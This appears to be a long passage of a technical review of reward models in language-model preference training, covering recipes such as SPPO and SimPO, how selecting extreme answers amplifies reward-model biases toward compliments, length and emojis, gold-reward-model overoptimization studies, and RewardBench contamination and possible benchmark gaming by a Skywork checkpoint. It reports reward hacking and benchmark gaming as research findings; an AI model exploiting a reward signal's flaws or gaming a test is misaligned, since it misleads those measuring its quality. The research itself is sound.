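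Other benchmarks moved less. On Arena-Hard, SimPO's win rate rose from 33.8% to 36.5%, and its scores on the multi-turn test MT-Bench did not change. Mathematics scores fell with both labellers. On GSM8K's school-level problems, the starting model scored 68.7%, the PairRM version 50.7% and the ArmoRM version 55.7%. In a separate evaluation, the lower learning rate preserved nearly all of the starting model's mathematics performance.

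Training Gemma-2-9B-it on ArmoRM's labels avoided this trade-off, raising its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4% while leaving its mathematics score about the same. Human voters also liked the trained model better, moving it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena.

Princeton NLP hosts a public 61,800-row dataset of ArmoRM-labelled pairs on Hugging Face, alongside checkpoints trained with SimPO, DPO and several other losses.

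### Recipes that keep the reward model's confidence

Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), the method that Wu and colleagues introduced, follows Snorkel's recipe closely. It uses the same prompts, PairRM, five answers and three rounds, and keeps the highest and lowest answers. But its loss contains PairRM's estimated win probability:

$$\left( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left( \hat{P}(y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right) \right)^2$$

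Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round, $\eta$ is a scaling constant, and $\hat{P}(y)$ is the answer's average probability of beating the five samples. The average includes the answer's comparison with itself, which counts as a tie. If PairRM gives an answer a 100% chance against each of the other four, $\hat{P}$ is $(4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9$ and the target is $0.4\eta$. For an answer with $\hat{P} = 0.6$, the target is $0.1\eta$. Even when the ranking is correct, overconfidence therefore harms SPPO, but it does not affect DPO or SimPO.

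Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to choose the training settings, keeping those with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. They then tried using it to pick the best of 16 answers from the finished models. They thus used one 0.4-billion-parameter checkpoint to label the data, set the training targets, guide the choice of model and pick some of the final answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, SPPO raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 17.1% to 28.5%, compared with 26.4% for Snorkel's model.

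Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, kept this setup and examined PairRM's confidence. They found that PairRM often gave extreme win probabilities to pairs of answers that meant almost the same thing. SPPO then trained the policy to separate answers with no real difference in quality. Their correction shrinks the win probability towards one half as the similarity $S$ of the two answers rises:

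$$\hat{P}_c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - S)\left(\hat{P} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A similarity of 0.9 reduces a win probability of 0.9 to 0.54. This adjustment and a second change, which keeps the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart, together raised Llama 3's length-controlled win rate from 38.8% to 41.0%. The gain is small, and the answers became about 11% longer. On Arena-Hard, SPPO's score fell from 31.0% to 29.8% over three rounds, while the corrected version's rose from 30.0% to 31.5%.

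| Recipe | Reward model | Answers per prompt | Labelling rounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | PairRM | 5 | 3 | DPO |
| SPPO | PairRM | 5 | 3 | SPPO |
| SimPO, first version | PairRM | 5 | 1 | SimPO |
| SimPO, version 0.2 | ArmoRM | 5 | 1 | SimPO |
| S-SPPO | PairRM | 5 | 3 | SPPO with corrected probabilities |

RLHFlow, the group behind ArmoRM, published its own iterative recipe in 2024. Chen and colleagues list it among the methods that generate new preference pairs during training, but don't name the model that labels them. FsfairX is a plausible candidate because its developers recommend it for iterative DPO, though that doesn't establish which checkpoint RLHFlow used.

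### Why taking the extremes magnifies a flaw

Suppose that one in ten sampled answers ends with a compliment to the user, and the reward model wrongly ranks every such answer above every answer without one. With five samples per prompt, the chance that none contains a compliment is $0.9^5 = 0.59$, so about 41% of prompts get a chosen answer with a compliment. The rejected answer contains one only if all five do, which happens about once in 100,000 prompts. Across 60,000 prompts, about 24,600 chosen answers would contain a compliment, and probably no more than one rejected answer would.

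If the reward model's scores were unaffected by compliments, about 10% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected answers would contain one. DPO and SimPO train the policy on the difference between the two answers in each pair, so pairs where only the chosen answer has a compliment would roughly cancel out pairs where only the rejected answer does. With the flawed reward model, every pair that differs in compliments pushes the policy in the same direction.

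If a feature appears in a fraction $p$ of answers and $n$ answers are sampled, the chosen answer has the feature with probability $1-(1-p)^n$ and the rejected answer has it with probability $p^n$. The table gives the share of chosen answers with the feature.

| Frequency in sampled answers | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
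| 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

Few real flaws in a reward model would decide every ranking. Suppose instead that scores follow a normal distribution and the feature raises an answer's score by one standard deviation. If 10% of answers have the feature and each prompt gets five samples, it would appear in about 22% of chosen answers and 3% of rejected ones, which is still a strong signal for a feature with no value.

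Iteration can compound the effect because the next round samples from a policy that has already learned the feature. If the first round raised the frequency of compliments from 10% to 20%, compliments would appear in 67% of the chosen answers in the second round.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on PairRM's labels with an alternative loss called IPO, and after three rounds its average answer had grown from 1,676 to 2,760 characters. PairRM scored this model higher than the final SPPO model. But with GPT-4 as the judge and no length control, the IPO model had a win rate of 22.5%, compared with 31.0% for the SPPO model. Wu and colleagues believe that IPO had exploited a bias in PairRM towards longer answers.

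Snorkel's model also grew wordier, with answers averaging 2,736 characters after three rounds of DPO. Meng and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with DPO on one round of PairRM labels, and its answers averaged 1,808 characters. Their model's length-controlled win rate was 26.8%, slightly above Snorkel's 26.4%. The teams used different training settings, so the extra rounds may not explain all of the extra length.

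Models can also pick up style from the labels. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, built one dataset by always labelling Gemma's answer as chosen and Mistral's as rejected. Gemma used more emojis, and models trained on the data picked up the difference. The length-controlled win rate of one of these models, a small Llama 3.2, fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. A fixed rule produced these labels, but a reward model that consistently favoured emojis would create the same contrast.

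### What limits the effect

A flaw has no effect on the labels if the policy never writes the feature that triggers it. If one answer in a thousand has the feature ($p=0.001$) and the policy samples five answers per prompt ($n=5$), only 0.5% of chosen answers would have it. The effect also weakens once the feature is common. The share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature is $1-(1-p)^n-p^n$. With five samples, this share peaks at 94% when half of all answers have the feature. At 90% frequency, when the policy has already learned the feature, the share falls to 41% because most rejected answers have it too.

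Using fewer samples weakens the selection, but using more doesn't always improve the results. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used ArmoRM to score between 5 and 200 answers per prompt and trained four models with DPO. When they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, results stalled or got worse as the number of samples grew. They then tried 21 ways of choosing the pair from 200 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean score with a rejected one two below gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the highest and lowest.

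The final recipe picks the chosen answer from all the samples but the rejected answer from only five. This improved benchmark results up to a point, but the chosen answers are still fully exposed to any feature the reward model scores highly. With 200 samples, a feature found in 1% of answers would appear in 87% of chosen answers if it always decided which answer scored highest.

Stopping early reduces the number of samples, but it protects less against the reward model's errors than that reduction suggests. In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored each answer as it arrived, using Nemotron and Skywork reward models, and stopped when another sample no longer seemed worth the computation. With Qwen2.5-7B and the Nemotron model, this cut the average number of samples from 32 to 7.8 and lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 36.0% to 33.5%. They also propose using the method to generate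 preference data. But it stops sooner when the best score so far is well above the average, and a feature that the reward model overrates would produce such a score.

Margin filters, which discard pairs with similar scores, help against random errors. Xiao and colleagues found that training on pairs with small score differences worked poorly. Llama 3 had a win rate of 34.6% when trained on pairs whose chosen answer scored only one standard deviation above the rejected one. But the same filter can increase the effect of a systematic flaw, because the flaw widens the score difference. In the compliment example, a filter that removed half of the unaffected pairs and none of the affected ones would raise the affected share from 41% to 58%.

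Length controls address only length and have no bearing on tone, formatting or flattery. SimPO's division by token count weakens the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability, which Meng and colleagues measured at 0.34 with the division and 0.82 without it. The division does not correct the labels, so if the reward model scores long answers higher, they are still labeled as chosen.

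Researchers disagree about what to do with pairs of similar answers. Chen and colleagues weaken the labels on such pairs because PairRM's confidence in them is often noise. Huang and Goyal favor such pairs, choosing the pair with the highest ratio of ArmoRM's rescaled score difference to a measure of how much the two answers differ. They reason that models learn more clearly from pairs with fewer irrelevant differences, and models trained on the reselected pairs did better. But if ArmoRM overrated emojis, two answers identical except for an emoji would get a very high ratio. The method relies on the reward model being right about small differences between answers, where Chen and colleagues found PairRM least reliable.

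A team can also create preference pairs without a reward model to label them. In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated each pair by steering the model's internal activations towards qualities such as honesty for the chosen answer and away from them for the rejected one. This takes two generations per prompt. The preferences come from contrasting instructions that the researchers wrote by hand, so a flaw in those instructions would affect every pair.

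## What happens when research treats a public reward model as the true standard?

Another way to avoid a separate reward model is to ask a chat model whether each answer is suitable and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared this with what they call the "gold-standard" pipeline, in which an 8B Skywork reward model labels the pairs. (IPO here stands for implicit preference optimization and is unrelated to the IPO loss mentioned earlier.) They sampled four answers to each of 4,000 prompts and trained two models with DPO.

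Across five benchmarks, Mistral 7B averaged 54.4 with its own labels and 53.1 with Skywork's. A 1B Llama model averaged 13.2 with its own labels and 14.9 with Skywork's. With one training run and 500 questions per benchmark, these differences are too small to show which labels work better. However, Mistral's instruction-following score fell sharply with Skywork's labels, from 40.1 to 31.7, compared with 39.2 with its own.

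Skywork's labels could do worse in this comparison because outside benchmarks measured the result. In many studies, the same reward model defines the correct preference and measures success, so no other labeller can outperform it.

### The gold reward model design

This practice goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before its answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Tracking this with people would have required human labels at many points in many runs, so they used a reward model instead:

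1. Take a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, and define its score as true quality. This is the gold reward model.
2. Have a policy write pairs of answers, and mark the one with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
3. Train smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels. They ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimize a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and record the gold score along the way.

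*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

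$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would come at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25. Best-of-n has a divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak would correspond to about 1,400 samples per prompt. At 60,000 samples, the gold score would fall from 1.25 to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

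Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell less as policies were optimized against them. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

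Gao and colleagues named two limits of their design, which matter more now that others have copied it. The design does not capture any mismatch between the gold model and what people want. The results also might not transfer to real settings, because reward models' scores correlate substantially with one another. In their experiments, the gold model and all the proxies used the GPT-3 architecture.

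### Public checkpoints take over the gold role

OpenAI's gold model was private, so later researchers had to train their own or download one. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) used a public film-review classifier as the gold model for one task and trained a Llama 2 model as the gold model for another.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, used PairRM to study which pairs are worth paying annotators to label. They sampled eight answers per prompt and used the policy's log-probability ratios to predict the reward difference within each pair. Labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted differences worked better than choosing pairs at random, and labelling those with the largest worked worse. They trained the policy with DPO directly on PairRM's labels, with no proxy reward model in between, and then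 used PairRM to evaluate the result.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ArmoRM as the ground truth in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and showed that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. Reinforcement learning works from differences between the scores of the policy's answers. A reward model can rank every pair correctly yet score the answers almost equally, which leaves the policy with almost no gradient to follow. They proved a lower bound on training time that scales as the variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

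One experiment treated ArmoRM as the true standard and compressed its score differences without changing its rankings. The compressed version was 100% accurate by definition, but training on it raised ArmoRM's original score more slowly than training on several less accurate proxies did. Early in training, one proxy raised that score more than training on ArmoRM directly did. After one epoch, the gain in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.51 with its accuracy on existing answer pairs. With longer training, the proxies' advantage faded and the ArmoRM score could start to fall.

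NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward was gold for Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who filled a gap in the 2022 results. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the gain grows roughly as

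$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation. More data helps slowly: going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 17%. The rule also implies that a team should let the policy drift further only in proportion to $\log M$.

Skywork's models have also become common references. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 for all preference labels and evaluation scores in its summarization experiments with smaller policies. For larger policies, which needed a stronger gold model, it used GPT-4.1 Nano.

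Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged two Skywork-Reward-V2 models and measured how much of a policy's proxy gain the gold score failed to confirm:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66. The gold score levelled off instead of falling as it had in 2022. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their penalty on divergence, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most runs. Training the proxy on more preference data helped. With best-of-64, the index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 pairs to 0.17 with 80,000.

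### A flaw in the reference doesn't show up

All these measurements count the gold model's errors as quality. Suppose the gold score is the sum of what people want and the gold model's own error, and the proxy score adds a further error. Suppose also that the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Selecting answers by proxy score then raises each part in proportion to its variance. If the proxy score rises by 2 points, 1 point is real improvement and each error contributes half a point, so the gold score rises by 1.5 points.

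The experiment would record a gold gain of 1.5 and a capture index of 25%, although the true loss is 50%. If the researchers then trained a perfect copy of the gold model, the index would fall to zero, but a third of the gain would still be the gold model's error. A method that copies the gold model's errors more closely will therefore look better than one that ignores them.

The size of this error depends on the checkpoint. Liu and colleagues report that the first 8B Skywork model scored 92.5% on RewardBench but agreed with only 62.1% of the human preferences in another test, PPE. Yet *Mitigating Reward Hacking* cited RewardBench standing to justify choosing the next version. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench overall, but *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced the model, reports only 76.8 on the harder chat comparisons.

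A reward model trained in-house won't necessarily agree with human raters much better than a public one does. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) simulated human raters with an in-house reward model that matched about three quarters of the human labels in its tests.

| Reference model | Human preference test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, first version | PPE | 62.1% |
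| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | PPE | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | PPE | 77.3% |
| Summarization model in *Integrated Value Guidance* | Summary comparisons | 73.6% |
| Simulator in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* | Anthropic helpfulness data | 75.5% |

Only the PPE rows are directly comparable. People also disagree with one another, so no model could reach 100%. Even good agreement on a fixed test may not last, because optimization produces answers unlike those in the test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes this point about its own gold model, which was trained to judge stories. It calls the model a learned anchor, not an independent measure of human writing quality.

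### What a fixed reference is good for

A fixed reward model is a cheap and reproducible standard, and teams reuse checkpoints in training for the same reasons. Wang and colleagues' main experiments needed gold scores for about 768,000 best-of-n samples and 360,000 answers written during training. That total is nearly nine times the number of human ratings NVIDIA paid for in HelpSteer2.

Some conclusions don't depend on how well the reference model judges responses. Razin and colleagues' argument about variance holds for any bounded reward function, and they got similar results with a different ground-truth model. Aouad and colleagues derived their rule mathematically, under simplified assumptions, before testing it with Nemotron. In both cases the reward model serves as a realistic target, and a different one should lead to the same conclusion.

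The claim that one training method produces better chat models depends on what "better" means, so a reward model biased towards length or formatting can change which method appears better.

### Checks against a second reference

Yang and colleagues defined PairRM as the truth, but they also had GPT-4 judge their models. Choosing pairs with small predicted differences did well under both judges. Under PairRM, splitting the labelling budget evenly over three rounds gave a win rate of 19.6%, and front-loading it gave 19.4%. Under GPT-4, the rates were 13.1% and 13.5%. The gaps are tiny, but Yang and colleagues recommended front-loading, even though it scored lower under PairRM.

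*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) compared ways of choosing which answers to label and found a larger reversal. When GPT-4o-mini replaced a scalar reward model as the source of preferences, the results of two existing methods, APL and XPO, reversed relative to a simple baseline. The paper's own method performed best with both sources. GPT-4o-mini's judgements were also noisier, so the reversal may reflect how noise affects the methods as much as a difference in preferences.

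Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, used reward models to build "ground truth" rankings of more than 4,000 language models. They then reweighted the questions in existing benchmarks to reproduce those rankings. For unseen models with at least 70 billion parameters, the reweighted benchmarks ranked 77.8% of pairs in the same order as the reward model ArmoRM, compared with 67.5% for the best single task. With a GPT-2 reward model as the reference for helpfulness, the figures were 62.0% and 62.1%, so the method had no advantage. The GPT-2 model may be a noisier target, but the conclusion of a study that used only one of the two reward models would have depended on which one it used.

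Wang and colleagues checked their two Skywork models on 444 pairs of answers. The two agreed with each other 91.4% of the time and with two Gemma 4 judges about 86% of the time. Models from one developer, trained on similar data, may share errors that raise their agreement.

The experiments that made the gold score part of the training reward relied on the Gemma judges for evaluation. In one, the gold score replaced the proxy's on a random 2% of answers, with a large penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer. This cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20, but the judges preferred the trained policy to the starting one 67.2% of the time, up only slightly from 66.6% without the penalties. The index alone would have made the rare penalties look much more successful than they were. Smaller penalties on 20% of answers raised the win rate to 71.4%.

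Tasks with known answers allow a stricter check than reward alone. Wan and colleagues tested their early-stopping rule on mathematics problems with a 3B Llama model, using the Nemotron and Skywork reward models separately. With each, the rule needed about half of the 32 samples. With Skywork, stopping early lowered the average reward from 1.72 to 1.66 but raised accuracy from 31.0% to 32.0%, a gain that may be due to chance. With Nemotron, both reward and accuracy fell slightly.

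### Checks against human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested the early part of the curve using datasets in which several people had rated each item. They showed that for a small divergence $K$, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

$$A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

With $d = \sqrt{K}$, this is the same form that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n, with $B$ in place of $-\beta$. The coefficient $A$ is proportional to the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the rest more accurately than with $A$ alone.

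The test against human ratings covered divergences only up to 0.10, less than the roughly 0.19 produced by choosing the better of two answers. The ratings therefore support the shape of the initial rise but provide no evidence about the later fall. Choi and colleagues went back to measuring quality with a frozen reward model in an experiment that trained a model with DPO. The gain was about half what idealized optimization would have given at the same divergence.

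## How do leaderboard rankings decide which reward models are adopted?

A developer has to train a chat model with a reward model to find out how well it works, and must repeat the training for each candidate. Benchmarks are quicker because they test the reward model alone, on answers where the benchmark's builders already know which one is better. RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released in 2024, was the first benchmark of this kind, and its public leaderboard became the usual place to look for a reward model.

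### How RewardBench scores a reward model

Before RewardBench, developers tested reward models on held-out human preferences. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, point out that accuracy on such data peaks at 60% to 70% because the annotators disagree with each other. For RewardBench they collected 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and looked for differences between the answers that someone could check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better answer higher.

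The prompts fall into four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). The final score weights the four sections equally, and Reasoning weights mathematics and coding equally, so one Chat prompt affects the score about five and a half times as much as one coding prompt. The original score also included a fifth section of older preference data at half weight. ArmoRM scored 89.0 with that section and 90.8 without it, so published scores for the same checkpoint can differ by more than the gap between adjacent models on the leaderboard.

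### High ranks and heavy use

Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models for the first RewardBench paper. ArmoRM came first, FsfairX third and Starling-RM-34B fifth. The leaderboard had over 150 entries by the time Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues published *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), which calls RewardBench the most popular benchmark for reward models.

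Few developers say why they chose a particular reward model. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report for the Swiss models of the same name, gives the clearest explanation. It says that its Skywork checkpoint "ranks highly on reward model benchmarks" and cites Skywork's own paper as evidence. For Rufus-Air, Amazon gave reproducibility as its reason, which explains why the team wanted a public checkpoint but not why it picked Skywork's.

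Researchers also use rankings to choose which reward models to study. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American English, selected 17 models that had done relatively well on RewardBench. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that one of its five models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

Download counts also tend to follow leaderboard rankings, with exceptions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, the two heavily downloaded models in their set of five, each topped RewardBench at release. But INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which has the highest score in the set at 95.0, had at most 634 downloads in 30 days. Developers seem to want the best reward model they can easily run, and this one needs roughly 140 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for an 8B model.

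*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the Skywork model had slipped to 11th and ArmoRM to 24th by September 2025. Both were still heavily downloaded in summer 2026. Ranking first may matter mainly because it gets a checkpoint into scripts and recipes, which then keep downloading it.

### The Skywork contamination

In September 2024, Skywork released about 80,000 preference pairs. The 27B reward model it trained on them took first place on RewardBench with a score of 93.8, 1.1 points ahead of the best model from another developer. Soon afterwards, Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's first author, reported in a GitHub note that the training data overlapped with the benchmark (natolambert, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*).

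Lambert's script split the prompts in both datasets into every possible sequence of 7 to 13 words, then looked for sequences that they shared. A shared passage of $L$ words contains

$$\sum_{n=7}^{13} (L - n + 1) = 7L - 63$$

such sequences. The strongest match, a request to play "20 Questions" about the user's personality, had an overlap score of 2,128, which is what an unbroken passage of 313 words would produce. At the other extreme, seven words in common were enough for a match, and two unrelated prompts can share a stock phrase of that length.

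The script matched 673 RewardBench prompts:

| Part of RewardBench | Prompts | Matched | Share matched | Weight of matched prompts in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 447 | 233 | 52% | 6.5% |
| Coding | 984 | 297 | 30% | 3.8% |
| Refusals of dangerous or offensive requests | 200 | 63 | 32% | 2.1% |
| Everything else | 1,354 | 80 | 6% | 4.9% |
| Total | 2,985 | 673 | 23% | 17.3% |

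If a reward model would have got 90% of the matched prompts right anyway, training on them could add at most 1.7 points to its score. That advantage is small but larger than Skywork's lead.

Lambert traced the contamination to Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset that supplied about a third of Skywork's pairs. The Magpie method gives a chat model, in this case Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an empty conversation, and the model fills in a plausible user request. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained the model on some of RewardBench's prompts, which it could reproduce if it had memorized them. RewardBench had also inherited some prompts from an older test that drew on popular training sets. Lambert called the contamination "unintentional" and would never have expected it in a Magpie dataset.

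Lambert published the matching prompts and a cleaned copy of the data, and the leaderboard gained a flag for models known to have trained on the original data. Skywork ran the same script and found matches in 5,402 of its own prompts. For version 0.2, it removed the 4,957 that came from Magpie Ultra. The other 445, which came from other sources, still matched 460 RewardBench prompts, so the new version was only partly decontaminated. Liu and colleagues thought the remaining overlap was probably harmless.

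They then retrained both reward models:

| Model and data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, version 0.1 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| 8B, version 0.2 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 93.1 |
| 27B, version 0.1 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| 27B, version 0.2 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |

Both averages rose after the pairs were removed, and so did both Reasoning scores, although most of the matches were in that section. Liu and colleagues argued that removing real contamination would have lowered the scores, and suggested that many of the removed pairs had trained the models toward preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's.

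That is plausible, because the script compared only prompts, not answers. RewardBench's mathematics prompts come with a reference answer and a faulty one. Skywork's copies came with two Llama answers that ArmoRM had ranked, so a model trained on them saw the benchmark's prompts but not its answers. The retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop, which weakens the comparison. But removing every remaining match gave virtually identical scores, so the overlap probably did little to put Skywork in first place.

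Other preference datasets also contained prompts that matched RewardBench. Liu and colleagues ran the script on Preference 700K, the dataset behind FsfairX and ArmoRM, and found 800 matching RewardBench prompts. For Nectar, the Starling team's dataset, the number was 381. A larger dataset will match more prompts by chance, but the flag Lambert described applied only to models trained on Skywork's data.

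In the same paper, Liu and colleagues report that filtering their data further raised the two scores to 95.5 and 96.8. They didn't release these models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gains came from overfitting to the benchmark or from a better reward signal.

### The dispute over Skywork-Reward-V2

By 2025, many reward models scored near the top of RewardBench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) calls the benchmark nearly saturated and biased towards reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, but uses it because it remains popular. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that improvements from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently carry over to newer tests. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, third on the leaderboard in September 2025, scored 94.4 on RewardBench but matched only 52.3% of the human preferences in PPE, barely better than guessing. FsfairX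 had a lower RewardBench score, 84.7, but matched 63.1% of those preferences.

Skywork-Reward-V2 seemed to solve this problem in July 2025 by leading on seven benchmarks at once. The best results came from an experimental 8B checkpoint, the 40M version. Skywork trained it on the usual 26 million pairs plus others it had discarded and then reused with the labels swapped. Zhilin Wang, who led NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project and builds competing reward models, responded in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) that if the model was as good as it looked, "we should all just use this model."

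Wang doubted that it was. Skywork had not released the new training data, and its paper did not test whether the reward models trained better chat models. The seven benchmarks also measured different things. PPE's human preferences and RewardBench 2, for example, had a correlation of 0.03, yet this model did well on both.

The JudgeBench result looked the most suspicious. The benchmark tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer to hard questions, and Wang measured the 40M version of the Skywork model at 82%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest effort setting, but it generated at least thousands of tokens of reasoning for each pair, while the Skywork model scored the answers directly.

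JudgeBench's knowledge questions are multiple-choice, and each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". This has no bearing on which answer is correct. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters from all 154 pairs, leaving the single letter that each answer also gave, and scored them again:

| Skywork reward model | Original accuracy | After the edit | Drop in points |
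|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First generation, Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First generation, Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M version lost a net 21 pairs, and the standard Llama version lost seven. The edit itself probably accounts for a drop of about five points, because the first-generation models show it too, and Skywork had assembled their data at about the time JudgeBench came out. The rest of the 40M version's drop suggests that it had learned JudgeBench's template. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one edit and 154 pairs, and Wang concluded only that the model "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark. Apertus used the standard Llama version, which had the smallest drop in the table.

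Wang offered several explanations. Skywork might have learned from its first dataset which training pairs suited the benchmarks, and selected those. Benchmark questions might have been in the training data but missed by word matching, for example because the options were shuffled or the wording paraphrased. Or Llama 3.1 might already have seen some of the material, since the Llama reward model beat the one based on the newer Qwen3. Wang put that gap at 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but these figures match the 40M version, which was trained on extra data. Between the two models trained on the same data, the gaps were 10.2 and 6.6 points.

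Skywork does not appear to have replied to Wang directly, but Liu and colleagues address two of the objections in a later version of their paper. They had originally removed any training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. For the later version, they searched for sequences as short as five words, in the answers as well as the prompts. A large Qwen model reviewed the new matches and found no real contamination. They also added reinforcement learning experiments, in which the V2 models trained better policies than the first generation.

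These additions strengthen the case for the standard checkpoint. They don't settle the question about the 40M version, which the new training experiments didn't include. A search for shared words can also still miss a paraphrase.

Wang's larger complaint was that leaderboards give developers a reason to withhold their training data. Publishing the data lets others check it for benchmark questions, and a developer can gain the same rank with less risk by publishing only the weights. Wang proposed labelling leaderboard entries by how open they are and keeping some test data private. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) replaces the fixed test with a method that searches a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the answers on which any two reward models disagree most, so developers have no fixed set of pairs to train on.

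### RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, the successor to RewardBench, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common chat-model benchmarks. The test covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", which are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Outside the ties section, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on the original.

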